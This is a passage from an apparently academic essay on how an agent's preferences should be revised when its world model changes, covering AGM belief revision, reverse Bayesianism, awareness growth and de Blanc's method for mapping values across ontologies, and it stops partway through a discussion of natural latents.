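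One repair is to rewrite the sailor's desire as "if I am in danger, I am rescued", which does not imply that she is in danger. But someone has to rewrite each desire separately, and this does not help with disjunctions. "I post the letter" implies "I post the letter or burn it", and a person who wants the first need not want the second. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross used this example in 1941 to raise a similar problem for the logic of commands.

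We could instead say that an agent wants something only if it is true in all the worlds she considers best. She then wants everything that follows from what she wants, so Dominance holds. But in the sailor's best world her boat was never sinking, so on this definition she does not want to be rescued. If she learns that the boat is sinking, and we count only the worlds that are still possible, she does want to be rescued. But now she also wants to be in danger, since she is in danger in all of those worlds.

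Hansson's approach avoids the problem by using sentences that compare options. "She prefers being rescued to drowning" does not imply "she prefers danger to safety". Dominance is as reasonable for these sentences as for beliefs, because transitivity constrains them as logical consequence constrains beliefs. However, the ordering ranks only the comparisons, not the goals behind them. If the sailor stopped caring about her safety, dozens of her comparisons would change together, but the ordering would not show what they had in common.

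The computer scientist Bernhard Nebel drops Dominance. As Doyle explains, Nebel ranks only the sentences in the agent's base, and the agent can put them in any order, regardless of which ones imply others. The agent also doesn't have to work out which sentences follow from which, something no general procedure can always do in richer languages.

But Doyle shows that a strict ranking of this kind can lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent has 1,001 aims of nearly equal importance and learns that the top one is incompatible with each of the others. Nebel's method compares the two sets she could keep by their highest-ranked members, so she keeps the top aim and drops the other thousand. A full entrenchment ordering could avoid this, because it also ranks disjunctions. It could place "at least one of the thousand" above the top aim, even if each of the thousand ranks below it.

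### Wanting two things but not both

Conjunctiveness rests on the fact that nobody can give up a conjunction of beliefs and keep both halves, but people can do this with desires. Suppose a patient with a headache would be glad to take either of two painkillers, but taking both would poison him. He can give up any desire to take both and still find each one attractive. The conjunction is then at the bottom of his ordering, below both halves, so the postulate fails.

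Comparisons avoid this problem too. If the patient accepts both "the first drug is better than nothing" and "the second drug is better than nothing", he can reject their conjunction only by rejecting one of them. Together, these sentences don't imply that taking both drugs is better than nothing. But this means he needs a separate preference about taking both.

The postulates also require the agent to be able to compare any two items. The violinist may be unable to say whether she is more attached to music or to her childhood home. If she counts them as equally entrenched and can't keep both, the AGM rules make her give up both. Doyle objects that an agent who is indifferent between two beliefs should be free to keep either. Lindström and Rabinowicz, who allow for several equally reasonable revisions, drop the requirement that she can compare everything. This seems truer to many people's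 values, but it leaves open some of the choices that entrenchment was supposed to settle.

### Can an ordering that describes revisions also guide them?

Suppose the violinist asks which of two values to give up, and a friend tells her to give up the less entrenched one. If that just means the one she would give up anyway, the advice is useless. The formal theory allows this reading, because an entrenchment ordering determines what an agent gives up, and an observer can also recover the ordering from what she gives up. Doyle cites a condition for doing so: unless p ∧ q is a tautology, p is at most as entrenched as q exactly when the agent loses p in giving up p ∧ q. In their result about preferences, Haret and Wallner likewise construct the ranking of comparisons from the agent's own revisions. An ordering obtained in this way describes her revisions but gives her no independent reason for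 them.

The best reply is that an agent's choices still have to fit together. Suppose she ranks four options 1, 2, 3, 4 and might have to respond to any one of three inputs.

| New preferences | She can keep only one of |
|---|---|
| 3 ≻ 1 | 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 3 |
| 4 ≻ 2 | 2 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4 |
| 2 ≻ 3 and 4 ≻ 1 | 1 ≻ 2 and 3 ≻ 4 |

If she would keep 1 ≻ 2 in the first case and 2 ≻ 3 in the second, she holds 1 ≻ 2 most firmly and 3 ≻ 4 least firmly. She can use this ordering to decide the third case, where she should keep 1 ≻ 2. Haret and Wallner prove that an agent who satisfies their postulates always chooses consistently in this sense.

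This constraint is weak. If she always keeps exactly one of the two comparisons, there are eight possible patterns of choice, and consistency rules out only two of them. An agent with bad priorities can satisfy it as easily as one with good priorities. All three cases start from the same ranking, so they describe what she would do in different circumstances. An agent that replaces its ontology only once may never face a second choice that could conflict with the first.

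Another way out of the circle is to start from reasons that do not depend on how the agent revises. Doyle treats revision as an ordinary choice, in which the agent picks the state she would most like to end up in. Her reasons can include anything she cares about, such as moral principles or the effort of thinking. But then nothing guarantees that the change will be small. Doyle's example is Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who would be better off not knowing facts that could get him tortured. Similarly, the unwilling addict might take the opportunity to drop his craving when he changes his mind about something unrelated.

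Doyle proves that when agents give up beliefs in this way, their choices are certain to satisfy only the AGM postulates of Closure, Inclusion and Success. On Doyle's account, an agent is conservative only if she prefers to be. The other postulates hold if she always prefers believing more to believing less and breaks ties by a fixed order. She then always keeps a single remainder, the method that gave the woman outside the shop a firm belief about the weather in Lima. For values, the assumption that an agent always prefers more to less is doubtful, since the addict would rather have one fewer desire.

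### An ordering in the old vocabulary

An ontological crisis adds a further difficulty, because an entrenchment ordering ranks sentences in the old language. Suppose the temperature agent also has the goal of holding the pressure steady, but is less attached to it than to its temperature goal. After adopting the quantum model, the agent can no longer find either goal in its model, so it has to translate the ranking as well as the goals.

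Dominance makes "hold the temperature steady" and "hold the average kinetic energy steady" equally entrenched, because they are equivalent in the classical model. If the agent has to choose between them in the quantum model, the old ordering gives it no basis for choosing.

The possible grounds for entrenchment do not directly settle the matter either. The agent has never held any of the goals it can now frame in quantum terms, so none of them has a long history or supports any of its other preferences. A new goal can inherit the history and supporting role of an old one, but only after the agent decides which old goal it corresponds to.

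## What does minimal change say when old options are split, merged, added or removed?

AGM does not directly cover changes to the set of options, because it works within a single language. The belief set, the input and the result all use that language's sentences. So do the worlds in Grove's spheres, since each world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is a set of sentences. A shopper who has never heard of the mineral jadeite cannot believe, doubt or give up the sentence "this pendant is jadeite". Learning the word gives her new sentences, but an AGM revision only adds existing sentences to her belief set or removes them.

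She could avoid this by enlarging her language before revising. Suppose she adds "jadeite" and "nephrite" and then learns that every piece of jade is one or the other. If this contradicts nothing she believes, Vacuity requires her to add it and keep all her existing beliefs, but she still has no view about which mineral any particular pendant contains. Applying the same procedure to her preferences would leave her with no view about which mineral she would rather have.

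### Revising a formal ontology

If the shopper had believed that all jade is one mineral, she would first have to give up that belief, which requires a contraction. Computer scientists face this problem with formal ontologies, files that list classes of things and the relations between them. They often write these files in description logics, languages that can express statements such as "every piece of jade is a mineral" but are usually simple enough for a program to work out what follows. In the mid-2000s, Giorgos Flouris and colleagues showed that many description logics, including those behind the web ontology standard OWL, allow no contraction that satisfies all six AGM postulates.

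The problem is Recovery, which requires that giving up a belief and then adding it back restores the original beliefs. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "this stone is jade" and "this stone is a mineral", and the first implies the second. An agent who believes both and gives up the second must also give up the first, which leaves her with no beliefs. If she then adds back "this stone is a mineral", she does not regain "this stone is jade", so Recovery fails. In classical logic she could have kept the conditional "if this stone is a mineral, it is jade", but this language has no conditionals. Many description logics are similarly limited because they cannot join whole statements with "if" or "or".

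The finding is less damaging to minimal change than it sounds, because Recovery has counterexamples even in classical logic. For belief bases, the encyclopedia gives another postulate, Relevance, that also prevents needless losses. An agent giving up p may drop a sentence q only if some part of her old base contains everything she keeps and does not imply p, but would imply p if she added q. In the two-sentence language, she may drop "this stone is jade" because that sentence alone implies the one she is giving up.

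### Splitting an option

Suppose the shopper values a jade pendant at 10 and a glass one at 5. She then learns that a jade pendant is equally likely to be jadeite or nephrite. Call the jade pendant X, its two varieties X₁ and X₂, and the glass pendant Y. Jeffrey's averaging rule requires

v(X) = p(X₁ | X) × v(X₁) + p(X₂ | X) × v(X₂)

If she still values jade at 10, the values of jadeite and nephrite must average 10. She could value both at 10, or jadeite at 20 and nephrite at 0. Either way, she still prefers jade to glass and ranks every gamble between the two as before. But she prefers nephrite to glass in the first case and glass to nephrite in the second. In general, if jadeite is worth t, nephrite is worth 20 − t, so she prefers nephrite to glass whenever t is less than 15.

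The shopper's old values do not favour (10, 10). To choose it, she has to add the premise that the new distinction does not matter. Her having always treated all jade alike does not establish this, because someone who cared only about jadeite, but could not tell the two kinds apart, would also have valued a jade pendant at 10. If she once said that any two jade pendants of the same size are equally good, then (10, 10) preserves that judgement and (20, 0) does not, but only if she meant it to cover differences she had never heard of.

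The premise also affects how she will value jade later. Suppose she learns that nine in ten of the jade pendants in a shop are nephrite. A jade pendant from that shop is still worth 10 with the values (10, 10), but with (20, 0) it is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so she would rather have glass.

Bradley's rule for changing desirabilities cannot help her choose, because it starts from the old desirability of each variety, and she had none. She could avoid adding a premise by keeping both candidates in a preference model like Hansson's and staying undecided between nephrite and glass. That is the most cautious response, but her old values won't help her choose if someone offers her one or the other.

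### Adding and removing options

Hansson's addition operation introduces a new option and doesn't change the agent's preferences among the old ones. Subtraction deletes an option and every comparison that involves it.

Suppose an Ethiopian restaurant opens near the diner who ranks the Afghan restaurant first, the Bangladeshi second and the Chinese third. It could go in any of four places in her ranking. Each resulting ranking keeps her three old comparisons and adds three new ones, so the four rankings tie when we count differences. If she keeps all four in her preference model, she has no view about where the Ethiopian restaurant belongs.

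If the Bangladeshi restaurant closes instead, subtraction removes two comparisons and leaves her preferring Afghan to Chinese. If the restaurant reopens, adding it back would not restore its old place in her ranking. She would do better not to subtract it at all, since she can still rank a dinner she can no longer buy.

Subtraction suits things that the agent no longer believes in, but it can preserve preferences that depended on them. A physician might rank bloodletting above purging, and purging above rest, by how well each restores the balance of the body's four humours. If he stops believing in humours, he deletes "balanced humours" from his options. The three treatments and his ranking of them remain, although he has lost his only reason for the ranking. A program that records the reasons for each preference would drop the ranking, but Hansson's models do not record reasons.

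### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists have studied additions in more detail under the name of growing awareness. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build an agent's possibilities out of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, the old four and five new ones. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

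At each level of awareness, the agent maximises expected utility. Two further requirements connect her preferences before and after she discovers a new consequence:

- Invariant risk preferences: she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same results in all the new states, she ranks them by their results in the old states, as she did before.

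Karni and Vierø prove that an agent meets these requirements exactly when she keeps her old utilities and the ratios between the old states' probabilities. Suppose the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and she now gives the five new states a total of 0.2. The old states keep four-fifths of their probabilities, which become 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. In ordinary Bayesian updating, an agent rules out some states and shares their probability among the rest in proportion. Here probability moves from the old states to the new ones, the reverse of that process, which explains the name.

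A similar result covers new acts. If an old state with a probability of 0.4 splits into two, the probabilities of the two new states must add up to 0.4, but she can divide that 0.4 between them as she likes.

The theory also covers discoveries about what known acts can lead to. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, but gave zero probability to a connection between them. An agent who uses only Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, but Karni and Vierø's agent can. Suppose a doctor values a bed without ants at 10, a bed with ants at 6 and yellow fever at 0. At first he prefers using the bowls, by 10 to 6. If he comes to think that the bowls bring a 50 per cent chance of fever, the value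 of using them falls to 5 and he removes them, even though his utilities have not changed.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict how probable the new states will be, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply an agent's first probabilities either. Similarly, their theorem requires the new utility function to agree with the old one on the old consequences, but does not limit the utility of a new consequence. In one of their examples, Columbus could have foreseen sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding an unknown continent. Their conditions require him to keep ranking the first three as before, but let him put the continent anywhere in the ranking.

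Later versions relax the setup. In a model by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), discovering a new consequence can also rule out some old states, so the agent adds and removes possibilities at once. Karni and Vierø (2014) let an agent anticipate discoveries and assign a utility to consequences she cannot yet describe, which might help her decide how much to explore. But if she gives the same value to everything she cannot describe, she will have no ranking of the things she eventually finds.

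In the original model, new consequences can be added, but existing ones never split. If "getting a jade pendant" is a consequence and jade turns out to be two things, keeping that consequence's old utility brings back the choice between (10, 10) and (20, 0).

### When new possibilities bear on old ones

Richard Bradley extended the idea from Karni and Vierø's model to propositions in general. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, quotes his advice that an agent who discovers possibilities incompatible with the old ones should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". For beliefs, this means keeping the ratios between probabilities. For preferences, the agent can keep the ratios between differences in desirability, because desirabilities have no meaningful zero and so their own ratios are meaningless. If the diner's restaurants are worth 3, 2 and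 1, she can keep the Afghan restaurant as far above the Bangladeshi as the Bangladeshi is above the Chinese.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that rationality requires this kind of conservation in general. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, they distinguish expansion, where an agent adds possibilities that exclude the old ones, from refinement, where she divides the old ones more finely. They argue that the rule about ratios fails for both.

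In their example of expansion, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely to him, relative to friendship, than it did before, and this change is not irrational.

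Their example of refinement is someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, who then realises that its language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so likely to choose a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she first thought the two genres equally likely. If she now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and thinks that 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers, her probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

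A defender of the rule can say that in each case the agent first becomes aware of a possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the second step would be a spontaneous change of mind that is hard to explain as learning. Even if the defender is right, the rule would apply only between the two steps, and the agent could end up with quite different ratios.

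The same objection applies to values. The jade example assumed that the shopper would keep her old value of 10, which limited what she could say about jadeite and nephrite, but she might reasonably give up the 10 itself. Suppose she values a box of eggs at 10 and a tin of beans at 5, and has never thought about hens. She learns that the eggs are equally likely to come from caged or free-ranging hens. On reflection, she values free-range eggs at 10 and eggs from caged hens at −4. The eggs are now worth 3 to her, so she prefers the beans. A rule that made her keep preferring the eggs would preserve a preference she formed without knowing something that matters to her.

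Steele and Stefánsson trace the problem to what possibilities are. In their model, a possibility assigns true or false to each basic proposition the agent can entertain. When she becomes aware of another proposition, every possibility must assign it a truth value too. Strictly speaking, her old and new sets of possibilities therefore have no members in common, and she can match old possibilities to new ones only by their descriptions. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for growing awareness.

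### Two descriptions that come apart

Mahtani raises a different objection, using two stories that have the same form but need opposite answers. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have probability 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

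In the second story, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so "tails" and "lion" each have probability 0.5. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

If you keep the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant", both must have the same probability, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The Stonehenge story has the same problem. So you have to change one of the old ratios, and the natural one to change differs between the stories.

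| Story | Before | A natural result |
|---|---|---|
| The singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob (a tenant) 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| The coin | Heads 0.5, lion (tails) 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

With the singer, you keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, and a tenant becomes more likely than the landlord. With the coin, you keep the ratio between heads and tails, and the lion becomes less likely than heads. Since the old probabilities were the same in both stories, no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both results. Mahtani suggests that you already had attitudes to the possibilities you had not consciously considered. Hearing of another tenant would hardly surprise you on your first visit to the flat, but it would astonish you if you had known the household for years. She thinks these dispositions help determine how your beliefs should change.

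Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that an agent whose awareness grows first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to cover it. He takes Mahtani's cases to show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all growth in awareness is refinement, and that orthodox Bayesian theory can handle it by including a catch-all proposition such as "something else". On that view, the other tenant was already part of "something else". For values, this would turn every addition into a split. A value for "something else" would limit the average value of whatever the agent discovers, but, as with jade, it would not rank the discoveries.

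Two values can agree under an old world model and differ under a new one, in the way Mahtani describes. Suppose you would rather help Bob with his rent than buy a coat. Since you think he is the only tenant, you would also rather help the tenant than buy a coat. When you meet another tenant, you have to decide whether you cared about Bob or about tenants. You will want to help her too if you cared about tenants, but you may prefer the coat if you cared about Bob. Your old ranking fits both, so keeping as much of it as possible does not settle the question. You may still know which you cared about if you remember why you wanted to help.

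### Merging options

People once thought the morning star and the evening star were different bodies, but both are Venus. A worshipper who didn't know this might prefer making an offering to the morning star over the moon, and to the moon over the evening star. Once he learns that the two stars are the same, his existing preferences rank Venus both above and below the moon.

A merger creates a conflict only if the old ranking put one of the merged options above the other. If he was indifferent between the two stars, he can give Venus their shared place and keep everything else. If he strictly preferred one, he must drop that preference, since he cannot prefer Venus to itself. He must also drop one comparison for each option ranked between them, as in Alechina and colleagues' formula for giving up a preference.

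As in that case, counting lost comparisons does not settle which ones to drop. Suppose he ranks the morning star first, then the moon, Jupiter and the evening star. He can put Venus above the moon, between the moon and Jupiter, or below Jupiter, and he loses three comparisons each way. The averaging rule does not support the middle position either. Jade had an average value because a pendant might be either of two minerals, but every offering to Venus goes to the same planet.

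He might avoid the conflict by describing his options differently. If he really preferred making offerings at dawn to making them at dusk, he still has two options and can keep his whole ranking. Discovering that the two objects are one merges his options only if his preferences were about the objects.

Sometimes the preference to drop is obvious. Oedipus would rather marry Jocasta than stay single, and would rather stay single than marry his mother. When he discovers that Jocasta is his mother, counting comparisons again gives a tie, but nobody thinks he should stay married. He wanted to marry her only because he did not know who she was. This is really a change of belief, because he could always have understood the sentence "Jocasta is my mother", and by his old values the marriage was already wrong if that sentence was true. The worshipper may have no such view about what to do if the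 two stars are one.

### Categories that cut across each other

A new classification can split and merge old categories at the same time. Suppose a diner values a meal of fish at 10 and a meal of meat from land animals at 4, and counts whales as fish. She then adopts a classification in which whales are mammals. This splits whales from her old category of fish and merges them with the land animals.

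She can start by dividing the animals into true fish, whales and land mammals, so that each group falls under one old category and one new one. Suppose one in ten of her old "fish" meals was whale, and one in five mammal meals is whale. If she values whale at 10, true fish is also worth 10, and a mammal meal is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. If she values whale at 4, like land mammals, true fish must be worth about 10.7 to keep the old average at 10, and a mammal meal is worth 4. Both assignments preserve her old values exactly. They differ in whether whale meat keeps the value of its old category or takes the value of its new one.

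This method needs groups that belong to both classifications. The temperature agent has none unless a map between its two models provides them. Without shared groups, it has no averages to preserve and no old consequences to which its risk preferences could still apply. Requiring it to preserve averages and risk preferences therefore constrains its new values no more than counting comparisons did.

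## Can a map between the old and new world models carry the values across?

De Blanc's method matches the states of an agent's new world model to those of its old one by comparing what the two models predict. It applies to models with a finite number of states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on that new state. Chance can affect both the new state and the reading.

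A model with n states is a set of probability tables. For each action x, there is an n × n transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next states from one current state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. T₀ˣ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ˣ and A₁ to the new one. The two models need not share any states, but the agent has the same actions and possible readings in both.

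### Building the map

The map φ runs from the new ontology to the old one, O₁ → O₀, and gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U(t)

Since the map covers every new state, every new state gets a utility. De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

- It depends only on the models' structure, not on the labels of their states.
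- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in their labels, φ matches each state with its counterpart.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly a perfect matching.

He expects the last condition to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble it and therefore each other.

He measures how close a map comes to a perfect matching by adding a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it may not exactly undo φ. The agent can then predict the result of an action by translating a new state into old terms, applying the old model, and translating the answer back. The result, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's prediction, T₁ˣ. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way. Computer scientists call this mutual simulation bisimulation. The sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to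 A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution p with an approximation q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero if the two are the same. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If q gives it no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

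Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description because the matrices in his printed formula are the wrong sizes to multiply. A commenter in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why he chose this divergence, which changes if p and q are swapped. De Blanc always treats the model's own matrix as the true one, but he gives no argument for the choice, and another measure might select a different map.

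### Four locations that turn out to be five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four locations have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

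Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, as a stretch, that it might stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old corridor, but now they are different.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, a method that starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements until none is left. Different starts led to different stopping points, and he reports the best of ten runs. Each row below shows how φ divides a new location among the old ones, numbered from the left.

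| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end corresponds to the old one, so it keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0. The sensors determine this correspondence, because a map that sent location 4 to the old right end would predict that the agent sees the right end from location 4. The new model rules that out, so the divergence would be infinite.

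The sensors do not distinguish the three inner locations, so the map has to rely on how the agent moves between them, and these movements match poorly across the two models. In the new model, an agent that moves left from the middle is certain to arrive at location 2. The prediction made through the old model treats the middle as a nearly even mixture of old locations 2 and 3, moves each one step left, and translates the result back. It gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.355, a loss of about 1.5 bits. De Blanc's remark that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the two ends, but not for the middle of the new corridor, which by his own figures comes back as the middle with a probability of just 0.276.

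The right end is therefore an easy goal to translate. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand at the second location from the left, so that its old utilities were 0, 1, 0, 0. The same map gives it new utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. It still likes the second location best, but it now also values the middle about half as much. It would choose the middle over a coin toss between the second location and the left end, since the toss has an expected utility of 0.5.

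The 0.503 is hard to interpret. The old corridor never existed, so the agent can't later find out whether the middle is "really" old location 2 or 3. Old location 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, location 2 is one step from the left end, and the middle is two steps from the right end. The map gives neither 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which would be right if the agent had cared about the distance from the left, nor 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which would be right if it had cared about the distance from the right.

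### What the method keeps small

De Blanc's method picks the map that minimises the mismatch between the two models' predictions. The old utility function is not part of that calculation, so the agent gets the same map whether it wants to stand at the right end or to avoid it. The values then change by however much the map dictates. Hansson's count and the Kemeny distance instead measure changes in the preferences themselves.

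This can distort values that nobody meant to change. Suppose the utilities in the old corridor were 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each step to the right was worth 1. The map turns these into 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. The first and last steps are still worth 1, but the two middle steps are now worth about half as much.

Colthurst (2013) raised a similar objection. He imagined a robot that wants to reach one end of a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its number. It then finds that the line has a hundred positions. If each old position corresponds to a block of ten new ones, the robot gains nothing by moving from position 10 to 19, then gains a whole unit by moving to 20. Colthurst thinks a robot that wanted to get to the end would want its utility to rise steadily. A reader replied that de Blanc's map can send one new state to several old ones, so the values need not jump.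 The corridor example partly supports this reply, because the middle gets a value in between, but the increases are still uneven.

Colthurst would take the map as given and let the agent choose among the utility functions that fit it. The agent starts with a prior, a ranking of possible utility functions by how plausible they are as values. It then picks the highest-ranked function that gives each block of new states the same average utility as the old state it came from. On the long line, valuing position y at y/10 − 0.45 meets this condition and rises steadily. This is the averaging rule from the jade example plus a rule for choosing among its solutions. Colthurst suggests that the prior should favour smooth functions, simple ones, and ones that respect the model's symmetries. He calls such considerations meta-preferences and says the robot's designer has to supply them. He sees no predetermined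 right answer about how cautious a robot should be with a newly discovered resource when it is already cautious about risking another.

### Two rooms that look alike

Requiring that labels make no difference can make an agent lose something it values. Suppose an agent's old model contains two rooms that look the same, joined by a door. At each step the agent can stay or go through the door. It wants to be in the first room, where its owner was born, so it gives that room a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0.

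If the agent replaces this model with an exact copy in which the rooms are called P and Q, the map can match the first room with either P or Q. Both matchings reproduce every prediction, so both have a total divergence of zero, and both satisfy de Blanc's condition about isomorphic models. One gives P a utility of 1 and Q a utility of 0, and the other reverses them. Which one hill climbing finds depends on its random starting numbers, so the agent may end up spending its time in the wrong room even though only the rooms' names have changed.

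The agent could break the tie if it remembered which room it was in, since it is still in that room after changing models. But de Blanc's models have no starting state, and his criterion does not use such memories. One of Colthurst's lesser objections to the method is that the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests a map as well. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and also explained how to combine velocities within that limit. If the new theory comes with a map, the agent does not have to reconstruct one from structure alone.

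Another possible repair is to include values in the comparison. Researchers in reinforcement learning do this with bisimulation metrics. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a metric asks whether two states give similar immediate rewards and also whether they lead to similar future states under every action. In one common form,

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γW(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

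Here P gives the probabilities of the next state. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the best returns an agent can expect from two states never differ by more than the distance d between them. Unlike EPIC and STARC, some of these metrics can compare models with different states. According to *BIFROST* (2026), a recent version works for any pair of decision processes, obeys the triangle inequality across them, and gives tighter limits on how much an agent can lose by carrying a policy from one to the other.

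These metrics need rewards in both models, and an agent in an ontological crisis has rewards only in the old one. It could search for new rewards that bring the new states as close as possible to the old ones, which would apply minimal change to models and values together. But this would not help with the two rooms, because rewarding P and rewarding Q would each reproduce the old model exactly, so the distance would be zero either way.

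Some readers may feel that a preference between two indistinguishable rooms is not worth keeping. Colthurst's preference for symmetry supports this view, since it counts against any utility function that treats the two rooms differently, including the agent's original one.

De Blanc presents his method as an ad hoc first step. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay fixed, and it does not handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. It is also too slow for large ontologies. As an alternative, he suggests giving the agent a single model with utilities for only some states and having it generalise from those to the rest. A commenter in the online discussion thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology already raises so many hard philosophical problems.

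### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed a rule that needs no algorithm. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* states that when X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would still prefer warm summers to cold winters, because the moving particles are the warmth they valued all along. They would not conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it.

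The rule assumes that the agent already knows what X consists of, so it takes the map as given, as Colthurst recommends. When a category splits, both kinds inherit its value by default. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, both kinds of heat would keep that value, just as jadeite and nephrite would both be worth 10. Arbital acknowledges that learning how different the two are might change people's minds, and then it is less obvious what should inherit the value.

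Arbital also describes a case in which the closest match is the wrong answer. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Imagine someone who decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When she learns that caloric doesn't exist, she could transfer her concern to whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity. She could also return to the feeling about warmth that she had before she heard of caloric, and attach that to the motion of particles. Arbital presents this second option as more appealing, because her theory about caloric rested on a factual mistake. To take it, she needs to know how she came to have the value. De Blanc's criterion uses only the two models, which do not contain that history.

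The LessWrong entry *Ontology identification* calls the general problem utility rebinding. Its example is a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the machine could only ever believe in classical atoms, its simplest explanation for quantum experiments would be that a gigantic classical computer is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation. If it accepted nuclear physics instead, it should presumably count any nucleus with six protons as carbon. But it would still have to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons, makes a proper diamond.

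According to the entry, nobody has a candidate formula for this. De Blanc's map is arguably one for very small models, but it conflicts with the entry's advice on doubtful cases. Under that advice, if a term has several possible matches, the machine should ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the matches, such as the 0.503 in the corridor. But to ask them, the machine may need to translate "programmer" too.

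Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to avoid translation by choosing something to value that every ontology contains. In their *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own way, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running under that hypothesis. An agent that cares only about computations can then use the same values under every hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) continues this work and describes the philosophy behind it, which holds that something exists if a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe. The temperature agent would first have to translate its goal into computations, but only once.

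### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Recent mathematical work asks when a translation is certain to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different latents, which are hidden quantities in their models. They define two conditions on a latent:

- Mediation: once an agent knows the latent, neither observable tells it anything more about the other.
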